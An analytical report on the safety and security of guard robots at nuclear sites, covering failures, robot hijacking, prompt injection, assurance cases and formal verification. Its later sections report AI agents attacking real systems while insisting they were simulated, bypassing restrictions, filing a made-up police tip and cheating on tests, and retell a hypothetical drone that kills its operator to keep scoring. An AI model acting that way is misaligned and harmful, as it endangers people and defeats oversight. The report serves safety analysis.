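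Technology may also have contributed to the intelligence failure. Roni Numa, the reserve general who led the inquiry into the handling of the plan, criticised the military for replacing human language experts with speech-to-text software, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Even an accurate transcript can lose the tone of voice that would have worried an experienced listener.

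Poor intelligence and thin staffing probably explain why the attack could succeed. Better masts alone would not have enabled 767 soldiers to stop 5,000 attackers. The loss of the network helps explain why the defence collapsed so quickly and why help was slow and confused.

But the military's inquiries found that commanders had stationed fewer troops behind the fence partly because of excessive confidence in it. This finding is the most relevant to guard robots, because an owner who buys them and then cuts responders is making the same trade. The military concluded that a border fence needs surveillance, firepower and personnel, and is of little use if any of the three is missing.

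That conclusion deserves some caution, because the military was investigating itself. According to Ynet, the expert committee judged only 9 of the military's 25 inquiries thorough and reliable. Those nine included the inquiry into how Gaza's border was defended, but not the one into the military's beliefs about Hamas, which is closer to the finding about overconfidence. However, a former chief engineering officer who investigated the barrier's failure similarly told N12 that a long and expensive project creates too much confidence.

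The Israeli military closed its inquiries into the 7 October attack on 4 October 2026, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no independent state commission on the third anniversary, three days later. Critics of the government fear that the longer Israel waits, the more evidence will disappear.

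### Cyberattacks combined with physical attacks

In Gaza the attackers had to reach cameras and masts to destroy them. If machines share software or a network, a cyberattack might disable many of them remotely, just before or during a physical attack. Security engineers call this combination of cyber and physical attacks a blended attack.

Sandia has been studying blended attacks, which combine cyber and physical methods, on hypothetical small reactors. In a tabletop exercise, specialists in computer and physical security talk through an attack together and judge how each loss would affect the guards. *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026), one such study by Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory, aims to help designers plan both kinds of security together, which should cost less and work better than adding one later. Sandia National Laboratories (2026)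 describes a series covering three reactor designs, including a microreactor, and calls cyber tabletops "novel and evolving". The results are expert judgements about hypothetical sites and can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

*Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks* (Moosir, 2024), an earlier Sandia study of a hypothetical microreactor, concludes that if a protection system depends on a single component, a cyberattack on that component could make the whole system useless. Moosir also stresses the response force and delay built into the site from the start. The study assumed that every part of the protection system was wired, so it did not have to consider the radio link that a patrol robot needs.

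One remedy is to divide the computer network into zones, with the strictest controls around the most important equipment. *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling* (2025), another Sandia study, applies this approach to physical protection systems. If patrol robots are in one zone and perimeter alarms in another, an intruder who gets into the robots' zone does not automatically reach the alarms. This would also limit the damage if the intruder took control of the robots instead of just disabling them.

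Zones are less convenient for the guards, who would probably like to see robots, cameras and doors on one screen. But each connection to that screen is also a possible route between zones. An owner could let the robots send pictures to the shared screen but accept commands only from a separate console. The guards would then have to learn two sets of controls, which might slow them down in an emergency.

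Separation also has to extend beyond the computers. Two alarm stations in different zones can still fail together if they share a power supply, and so can two radio systems with antennas on the same mast. The owner of a remote microreactor may not be able to afford a second copy of everything. In that case, thick walls and heavy doors are especially valuable because they still delay attackers without power, software or a data link.

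## How a guard robot can act against its own side

A guard robot that stops working leaves a gap in a site's defences, but one that keeps working and acts against its own side can run over a guard, block responders or shoot the wrong person. A robot might leave its route and drive at a guard because a part has broken, its software has wrongly classified the guard as an intruder, or an unauthorised person is steering it. The cause might also be control software that learned its job by trial and error and found a way of doing it that nobody wanted.

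| Cause | What has gone wrong | What the operator may see |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A part or program no longer does what its designers intended | Movements that match no command and serve no purpose, sometimes just after a repair |
| Misidentification | The machine works as designed but takes a friend for an enemy | An ordinary alarm, with nothing to suggest that the target is a colleague |
| Capture | An outsider or insider is giving the orders | Purposeful movement, commands that no operator sent, or controls that no longer respond |
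| Unwanted solution | A learning-based controller pursues its task by means its designers did not foresee | Good results, with skipped steps or broken rules behind them |

These signs overlap, and a competent attacker could make capture look like a breakdown, so an operator would have to stop the robot first and diagnose it later. The diagnosis still matters because it affects whether the site can trust its other robots. A stolen password or a badly trained program may affect all of them, unlike a stone in one robot's wheel.

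### Faults: the gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. The official account gives a more ordinary cause, but people still cite the accident as a case of a computer running amok, and the magazine Wired called the gun a "robot cannon".

Defence minister Lekota told parliament that eight twin-barrelled guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at targets up to 2 kilometres away (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row of other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

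The guns had two modes. In electric mode, the barrels could move, but a computer kept them within preset boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrels in place. Lekota said all eight guns were on manual that day. If so, the computer was not aiming the gun, and its boundaries were probably not protecting anyone.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the connection broke between the gearbox that turned the gun and the lever that switched it between hand and motor drive. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns turned out to have sheared pins.

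Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. That was weak evidence that the guns were safe. If the ten pins had already sheared by then, the chance that eight guns picked at random would include at least one with a sheared pin was about 87 percent.

Several points remain in dispute. The army first investigated a possible software glitch, ITWeb reported, but the board and the police later ruled it out. They also found no negligence, but Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the gun's end-stops had apparently not been in place. These would have kept the gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its power if it started to.

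Even the number of shots is uncertain. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) describes hundreds of shells, while Engelbrecht gives eight in two seconds. Guns of this type usually fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so Lekota's 15 to 20 shots would have taken about two seconds, not one.

The full report might have settled these questions, but a spokesman said it was unlikely to be released in full, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Opposition politicians were still demanding the full report under the next minister.

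The mechanical explanation is convincing because inspectors found sheared pins in other guns too. A broken pin explains why the gun could swing, but not why nothing stopped it. Young's point about the end-stops addresses that second question, which the board's published findings don't answer.

The crew's only warning was the jam, and jams are normal. Hosken and colleagues report that an officer risked her life trying to stop the gun but failed. Nobody can diagnose a fault and press a button in two seconds, so only something already in place, such as a steel stop, could have saved the other crews. A site with mounted guns could also test each gun unloaded after a repair, with nobody in its possible line of fire. Unarmed machines can be dangerous too. In 2013, a malfunctioning target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville.

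### Misidentification: the Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Less than two weeks later it shot down a US Navy aircraft returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

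The Patriot battery could hit the Tornado without any part of it breaking. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado happened to fit them as it descended towards its base.

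The computer also checked whether the aircraft answered an electronic challenge known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler challenge. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

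The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

A person approved this shot. When the ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has only the machine's information and has learned to trust it.

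The Defense Science Board also pointed out that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, which was only one in every 20,500 flights but 18 percent of the 11 targets it engaged.

The ratio of friendly people to attackers would be even more lopsided at a nuclear plant, where an automated sentry might never encounter a real attacker. If 400 people each enter and leave once a day on 250 days a year, they pass the gate 200,000 times. A sentry with the same error rate would wrongly target someone about ten times a year.

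People can also mistake a friendly machine for an enemy. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, thinking it was an enemy one. According to Fox News, the battery had been tracking the aircraft by mistake. Police arriving at a plant during an attack might similarly shoot at its robots, particularly if nobody had told them what the robots look like.

The British commander who reviewed the case recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. A site that gives its staff radio tags could likewise test each tag at the gate. Its machines should also treat a missing reply as "unknown", since a flat battery is a much more common reason for silence than an attack.

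### Silent failure

The Tornado's IFF had failed and the Patriot's screen was wrong, but neither crew knew about the fault in its own equipment. Engineers call this a silent failure, in which a machine responds correctly to false information. It gives no error message because its software detects no fault.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the head of a company in this field, gives a formal definition. In words,

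silent failure = the system approves an action, and either the action is wrong for the real situation or the evidence was too weak to justify it

The second condition means that a failure can be harmless. A robot that drives round a blind corner without checking has failed silently even if nobody was there. This makes the definition useful to a site owner, because accident records leave out failures that happened to cause no harm.

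Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin = 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

A robot should slow down or stop if something blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor. If it relies instead on an old map that shows an empty aisle, it will carry on. The order to fetch a pallet is harmless, the motors are working and the planned route is sensible, so checks on these would find nothing wrong.

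An outdated map is far more dangerous when the robot is moving fast. At 32 kilometres an hour, which the Nevada robots could reach, a robot with the same reaction time and braking would travel about 27 metres before stopping. A guard who was missing from its map and standing 20 metres ahead would be in serious danger even if the robot detected them at that moment.

The robot's display may show the operator no sign of a silent failure, and a high confidence score does not rule one out, as the false intruder reports at Anniston showed. The operator can detect the mistake only by comparing the robot's picture with a separate source, such as a fixed camera or a guard on the radio. A runtime monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor may therefore miss it too.

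### Capture

A captured robot obeys the wrong person, even though it may work perfectly. An outsider has to get in through a network, a radio link or a supplier, while an insider, such as a maintenance technician, may already have a password and a legitimate reason to be near the machine.

Security researchers have repeatedly found commercial robots that attackers could take over. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within wireless range could use it to take full control of a robot, and one compromised robot could infect others nearby. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had stopped answering them. Days after the story appeared, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

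This matters for guard work because some dealers sell the company's robots as guards. GoLabs (2026), a Texas dealer, advertises Unitree's four-legged robots for places that include nuclear industrial zones, though the advertisement doesn't show that any nuclear site has bought one. A site that did would need to know whether its own robots had received the fixes, since a robot may remain unpatched after the manufacturer announces them.

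Criminals have taken over robots as well. In 2024 strangers took control of robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. One owner saw in the app that someone was using the camera and remote control. He changed the password, but the machine soon started moving again and shouted racist abuse. The maker, Ecovacs, blamed passwords stolen elsewhere and promised a security update.

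Those intruders wanted the owner to notice, but someone planning to attack a reactor would probably want the robot to look normal until the last moment. An insider is even harder to spot, because the commands come from a genuine account. The only clue may be a valid order at an odd time, such as a change of patrol route just before a fuel delivery.

Robots that run on AI models could also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. The safety company Gray Swan tested this attack on software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against the best model and 94.3 percent against the worst. These tests did not involve robots, but they suggest that a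 robot's vulnerability would depend heavily on which model it runs.

### Learning-based controllers and the drone story

Engineers train a learning-based controller by scoring its behaviour rather than writing every rule, and it learns whatever raises the score. If the score only roughly matches what they want, the controller may learn to exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a patrol robot scored on having few false alarms might learn to avoid the side of the site where deer trigger them.

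In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the ones in which it grasped a ball better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Learned behaviour like this is also hard to predict from the design. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that controllers built on explicit rules and symbols are often easier to check than those built by machine learning, though learned controllers usually cope better with large problems.

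The most famous example is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that scored points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After it was penalised in training for doing this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to communicate with it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the scenario was hypothetical.

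The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but a made-up example shows its logic. Suppose ten targets are worth one point each and the operator forbids three strikes. An obedient drone scores 7, while one that first kills the operator scores 10. If killing the operator carries a 5-point penalty, that plan scores only 5, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still scores 10.

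Killing the operator or cutting the link helps the drone only if it may fire when it receives no signal. If every shot needs an approval signal that the drone cannot forge, either act reduces its score to zero. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against treating silence as permission, but a much weaker one against using learning-based controllers at all.

### What AI agents did in 2026

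Evidence about such behaviour now comes from software agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed the models' "biased reasoning", which meant interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and their "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

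A guard robot could be similarly confused, because its developers would train it largely in simulations and its owner would test it in mock attacks. If it mistook a real guard for part of an exercise, or a live weapon for a training one, it could kill someone through the same kind of reasoning. This is only an analogy, since none of the models in these incidents controlled a robot.

The models pursued their assigned task too hard. Anthropic found no other goals, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It also found that a monitoring program that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Asking a robot to explain its actions is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether something is wrong.

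In October 2026 Anthropic reported more cases, which it considered much less serious. In most, a model worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In the case closest to guard work, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip with a made-up sighting related to an unsolved murder. Anthropic thinks the model was filling in a form with example text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. A guard robot that reported a made-up sighting at a reactor could send armed responders to the wrong side of the site.

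How often agents misbehave depends heavily on the model and the test. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on a different test, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent and Grok had the highest at 78 percent.

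Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 20 chances a day, a model that cheated 0.8 percent of the time would cheat about once every six days, and one that cheated 4.1 percent of the time would cheat nearly every day. These are rough illustrations, because the tests deliberately offer chances to cheat, and cheating on a computer task is very different from running someone over.

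### Whether guard robots run on such models

There is no public evidence that any guard robot in service lets a model of this kind decide what to do about a person. Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026) says the robots now patrolling data centres and public places only observe and leave every response to people. That claim is too broad to verify, but individual cases support it. According to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, a robot on trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal since June 2026 uses AI to spot unattended bags and people lying on the ground, then alerts a controller, who decides whether to send a guard.

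AI that recognises objects in video can misidentify someone or fail without raising an alert. Unlike the agents in the 2026 incidents, though, it does not plan its own way round a restriction. GoLabs calls its robots "fully autonomous", but customers assign their patrol routes and checkpoints on a map.

The gap may be closing. In February 2026, Certis, a Singaporean security firm, and FieldAI, an American robotics company, announced a partnership to deploy autonomous robots in security work. FieldAI builds large learned models that steer robots through places they have not mapped. *Robot.com Unveils R-dog* (2026), a manufacturer's press release for a delivery robot, calls these models the robot's "autonomy brain" and claims they prevent hallucinations, but gives no test results to support this. Choosing a path across a car park is also a much narrower job than deciding how to complete a mission.

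Language models can already send commands to commercial robots. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got a Unitree robot dog, which took commands through a language model, to accept harmful instructions. A buyer would therefore need to ask the supplier which functions use a learned model, whether that model can choose actions or only describe camera images, and whether a software update could change any of this.

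## Gathering evidence that a guard robot can be trusted

A supplier can explain which of a robot's functions use a learned model, but the site owner has to decide whether to rely on the robot. The owner needs evidence that the robot does its job, that it does not harm people on its own side, and that outsiders and insiders cannot easily tamper with it. The owner needs all three because a robot that never leaves its charger would meet the last two requirements fairly well without guarding the site.

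These aims often conflict. For example, a faster patrol catches more intruders, but the robot needs more distance to stop. With the reaction time and brakes of Or's warehouse robot, it would need 1.4 metres to stop from walking pace and 27 metres from the Nevada robot's top speed.

Safety can also conflict with security. A remote stop command protects people from a runaway robot, but an intruder could use it to switch off the patrol. Requiring a password and a second person's approval would make the command harder to misuse but slower to use. Software updates cause a similar problem. Delaying an update leaves a known flaw open, but installing it immediately means running software that nobody has tested at that site.

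### From a claim to the evidence for it

Engineers justify trusting a machine by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim, split it into smaller ones, and attach evidence to each, so that someone who doubts the conclusion can see which part to question.

A useful claim about a guard robot is that, during an outdoor patrol, no part of it crosses into the vital area, the locked part of a plant that contains the equipment an attacker would most need to destroy. The argument could be that the robot plans routes outside the area, a separate device stops it if it strays, and a physical barrier blocks it if both fail. This claim is more useful than "the robot never enters the vital area", because no evidence about a physical machine can prove "never" and technicians may sometimes need to take the robot inside for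 repairs.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The planning software never chooses a route across the boundary | A check of every route it can produce from the site map | An outdated map |
| The robot's estimate of its position is accurate to within 1 metre | Measurements on site, in all seasons and weather | A moved landmark or a poor satellite signal |
| A separate monitor stops the robot before the boundary | Braking tests at full speed on wet and icy ground | Worn brakes, or a sensor shared with the navigation software |
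| The robot cannot get through the barrier | The barrier's strength compared with the robot's weight and speed | A door that staff have left open |
| Nobody can change the map or software alone | Access records and attempts by an independent team to tamper with the robot | Two people working together |

Writing out the case also shows which numbers must be consistent with each other. If the position estimate can be wrong by 1 metre and the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop at walking pace, the monitor must act at least 2.4 metres before the boundary. At 32 kilometres an hour, it must act 28 metres before the boundary, which may be impossible on a crowded site. The owner would then have to lower the speed limit near the vital area.

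The barrier is probably the best part of this argument, because it works whatever the software does. In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) similarly suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm.

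An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong, because evidence supports a claim only for the conditions in which testers gathered it. At Lohatla, a tester could have collected good evidence that the computer kept the guns within their boundaries, but according to the defence minister the guns were in manual mode on the day of the accident. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the site will use the machine in the way it was tested.

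### What a run of clean trials can show

The most obvious evidence is a record of trials without a failure. Suppose that a robot has the same chance p of failing in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

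The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this value, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians call the value the 95 percent upper bound. Sandia used the same reasoning when it claimed 92 percent detection after catching all 35 walkers.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
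|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 |

A site that holds one mock attack a year and wins ten in a row has a record that sounds excellent. Yet a site that really lost one attack in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of winning all ten. (For so few trials the 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent, which is slightly too high.)

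Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 trials a day, that is just over four years of testing. If the robot fails once, the total rises to about 47,000 trials.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Even if General Dynamics' demonstration vehicles had no dangerous failures in their reported 8,000 hours, the true rate could still be about one every 2,700 hours, or about three a year for a robot that patrols continuously.

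These figures hold only if the trials resemble the conditions the robot will face, and an attacker can make sure they don't. A robot might work perfectly except in one combination of light and weather that occurs for one hour in 10,000. Random testing would put its failure rate at 1 in 10,000 or better, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could wait for that hour, when the robot would fail every time. Failure rates from ordinary trials are therefore a reasonable guide to accidents but a poor one to attacks, for which a test team looking for weaknesses is more useful than thousands of routine patrols.

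Software updates cause a different problem, because the earlier trials tested the old version. If the owner updates the robot every month and tests it 20 times a day, each version gets about 600 trials. Even if a version passes them all, its true failure rate could still be 0.5 percent. Discarding all the earlier evidence after every small change would be excessive, since a new battery display is unlikely to affect the brakes. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report from the British regulator on trial uses of AI, recommends judging which changes could invalidate earlier evidence and repeating only the tests they affect. This is sensible but harder with a learned model, because retraining it to recognise deer could also change how it recognises people.

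Simulation can produce 30,000 trials overnight, but errors in the simulation will affect every one of them. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for catching space debris, in which the limits of the real hardware caused problems for requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation. Simulation is a quick way to find faults, but only trials on the real machine can show how closely the simulation matches it.

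CNSC, ONR and NRC believe that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because the software has too many internal states to test them all. Engineers therefore need a way to draw conclusions about untested cases.

### Proofs about a nuclear inspection robot

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a certain property. In one common method, engineers write a simplified model of the software and a precise statement of the property, and a program called a model checker examines every state that the model can reach. If the property fails anywhere, the checker produces the sequence of events that led to the failure. This method covers rare combinations of events that testers might never try, but the result applies to the real software only if the model is accurate.

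In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a planned patrol of a nuclear storage site. In their scenario, a small wheeled robot called the Scout Mini visits four points in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. The patrol is much like a guard robot's, except that the Scout Mini looks for radiation instead of intruders.

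The design includes a safety wrapper, a small program that sits between the navigation software and the motors and can block any command. It is a kind of runtime monitor, which is a simple, separate program or circuit that watches a complex machine and limits or halts it when it breaks a rule. The wrapper has three modes.

| Mode | Radiation | What the robot does | Commands from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
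| Patrol | Below the lower threshold | Follows its route at full speed | Accepted |
| Caution | Above the lower threshold | Continues along its route at reduced speed | Ignored |
| Emergency retrieval | Above the upper threshold | Stops and waits for someone to collect it | Ignored |

A low battery ends the mission in any mode.

The researchers described the wrapper in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked it with the program FDR4. The model had only 209 states, so FDR4 could examine all of them. It confirmed that the wrapper never gets stuck and that the same events always produce the same response. They also wrote checks that the robot changes speed correctly when the radiation changes, that it visits the points in order, and that it cannot leave emergency retrieval by itself. They report that no operator command can bypass the wrapper in the caution or emergency mode.

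FDR4 does not deal with chance, so the researchers built a second model in a program called PRISM. They assumed that each reading had an 8 percent chance of being at the warning level and a 2 percent chance of being critical. They also assumed that each move had a 1 percent chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. In this model a full patrol takes four moves, so

chance of entering a forbidden zone = 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039

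or about 4 percent per completed patrol. A robot that patrolled once a day would enter a forbidden zone about 14 times a year. The 1 percent is an assumption and not a measurement, so this is no forecast for a real robot. But it means that the study gives no support to a claim like "the robot never enters the vital area". The wrapper reacts to radiation, and nothing in the PRISM model stops the robot from taking a wrong turn.

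A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. The researchers describe one of their PRISM checks as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers emergency retrieval. But the formula beside it is true only if the robot is certain, at some point, to meet critical radiation and be in emergency retrieval mode. Most patrols in their model never meet critical radiation, so the formula would be false even if the wrapper worked perfectly. Small mistakes like this are easy to make, so a second person should compare every formula with the plain-language requirement.

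Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote software that turns the PRISM results into an assurance case and updates it whenever the properties change, which avoids copying errors. The case shows that the model has certain properties, but a person still has to argue that the real robot behaves like the model. The researchers plan to add monitors that would check the assumptions during operation and reopen a claim if confidence in it fell too low. They report no tests on a real robot or in a simulated building.

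### Safe-ROS: from proof to a real robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes tests on a real Scout Mini robot, though only in a laboratory. Its evidence is not fully independent of the radiation study's, because Dennis worked on both and both teams were mainly at the University of Manchester. ROS stands for Robot Operating System, widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. Companies and researchers share thousands of ROS packages, many of which have never been formally verified.

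Safe-ROS leaves the ordinary navigation software unchanged and adds a small safety program whose one rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The safety program reads the distances from the robot's laser scanner. When one falls below the limit, the program sends a stop signal to an "interceptor" between the navigation software and the wheels. The interceptor then replaces every speed command with zero.

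The team used a model checker for decision-making programs to prove that whenever the safety program has recorded "too close", it will eventually record "stopped". They used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the interceptor sends only zero speeds while a stop is requested and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

Both results cover less than they seem to. As Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge, "eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker could not handle exact times. The proof also covers only what the program records, and the program records "stopped" immediately after sending the stop signal, so the proof would still hold if the brakes had failed. The team left the raw laser data out of the model, so the proof does not cover a scanner that misses an obstacle. The Dafny proof applies to a version of the interceptor that the team rewrote for the purpose, but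 the robot runs a Python version, so someone has to check that the two behave alike.

Timing could matter a great deal when the limit is 5 centimetres. A robot with the reaction time and brakes of Or's warehouse robot could stop in that distance only from speeds below about 17 centimetres a second, which is much slower than walking pace.

The interceptor also lets the robot drive unless a stop signal arrives, so if the safety program crashed, the robot would keep driving without it. A more cautious design would let the robot move only while the safety program kept sending an "all clear" signal, but then every brief software fault would halt the patrol.

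The robot did well in limited tests. In a simulated nuclear store, it came too close to walls so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software, and the safety program still had to intervene several times afterward. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. It stopped every time it detected one within the limit. The researchers do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If there were ten trials, the upper bound would be 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

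In these tests, the safety program and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a broken scanner could give both programs wrong data. Benjumea and colleagues say a finished system should use separate computers and sensors.

They also warn that stopping does not always make a robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. This problem is more obvious in the radiation study, where the robot stops when radiation is at its highest. That leaves it in about the worst place on the route, both for itself and for whoever has to fetch it.

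Farrell and colleagues include the nuclear inspection robot among their case studies but still consider acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings an open problem. The proofs can still rule out whole classes of design error in the small program that has final control over the motors, where an error would do the most damage. They help much less with the cameras and learned models that a guard robot needs to recognise people.

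### When a robot ignores its operator

Abeywickrama and colleagues made their robot ignore the operator in caution and emergency retrieval so that nobody could override the safety rules. Otherwise, an operator in a hurry might send the robot at full speed into a radioactive area. On a guard robot, a wrapper that blocks dangerous orders would also limit the damage if someone gave orders using the operator's stolen password.

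In caution mode, however, the operator loses control of the robot while it keeps driving along its route. The PRISM model rejects all speed and heading commands, including an order to slow to zero. The researchers do not describe a separate stop command that would still work in this mode.

The PRISM model also has no transition from caution back to patrol, so a single warning reading shuts the operator out for the rest of the trip. Either this or an emergency stop would happen before the last move in about 27 percent of patrols, given the probabilities the researchers assumed. A faulty radiation sensor could also shut the operator out when there was no danger.

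An operator may see something that the robot's sensors have missed, such as a colleague lying on the road. A better rule would be to accept any command that slows or stops the robot and refuse those that speed it up or change its route. Engineers could verify this design just as easily, by checking that a stop request stops the robot in every mode. The owner would still have to decide who may send that request, because a stopped robot no longer guards the site.

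A model checker would confirm that the original wrapper ignores the operator and that the alternative obeys a stop command, as each was designed to do, but it cannot show which design to use. People have to make that choice, preferably including the guards who will work near the robot.

### How nuclear regulators classify equipment

Nuclear regulators ask for stronger evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. In the US, the top class is "safety-related" equipment, which must keep working during an accident to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down or limit the release of radioactivity. British practice ranks safety functions in categories A to C and equipment in classes 1 to 3, with A and 1 the most important.

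Safety terms can mean different things in different documents. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, uses "safety-related" for equipment with only a minor effect on safety and "safety-critical" for the top level. It grades the risk of using AI by the effect of a failure and by how easily people or conventional monitors would notice the failure.

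| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard also rates the risk as low if the AI only informs or advises people, medium if it has limited control, and high if it is fully autonomous. It recommends testing assurance methods on systems with up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

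Adelard designed these ratings for equipment that helps to run a plant, but they are also useful for thinking about guard robots. A patrol robot can pose a serious risk even if it only informs or advises a guard by sending pictures. Its worst failure is to miss an intruder, in which case nothing appears on the screen. That failure is serious and hard to notice if the site has removed a guard or a fixed sensor because of the robot.

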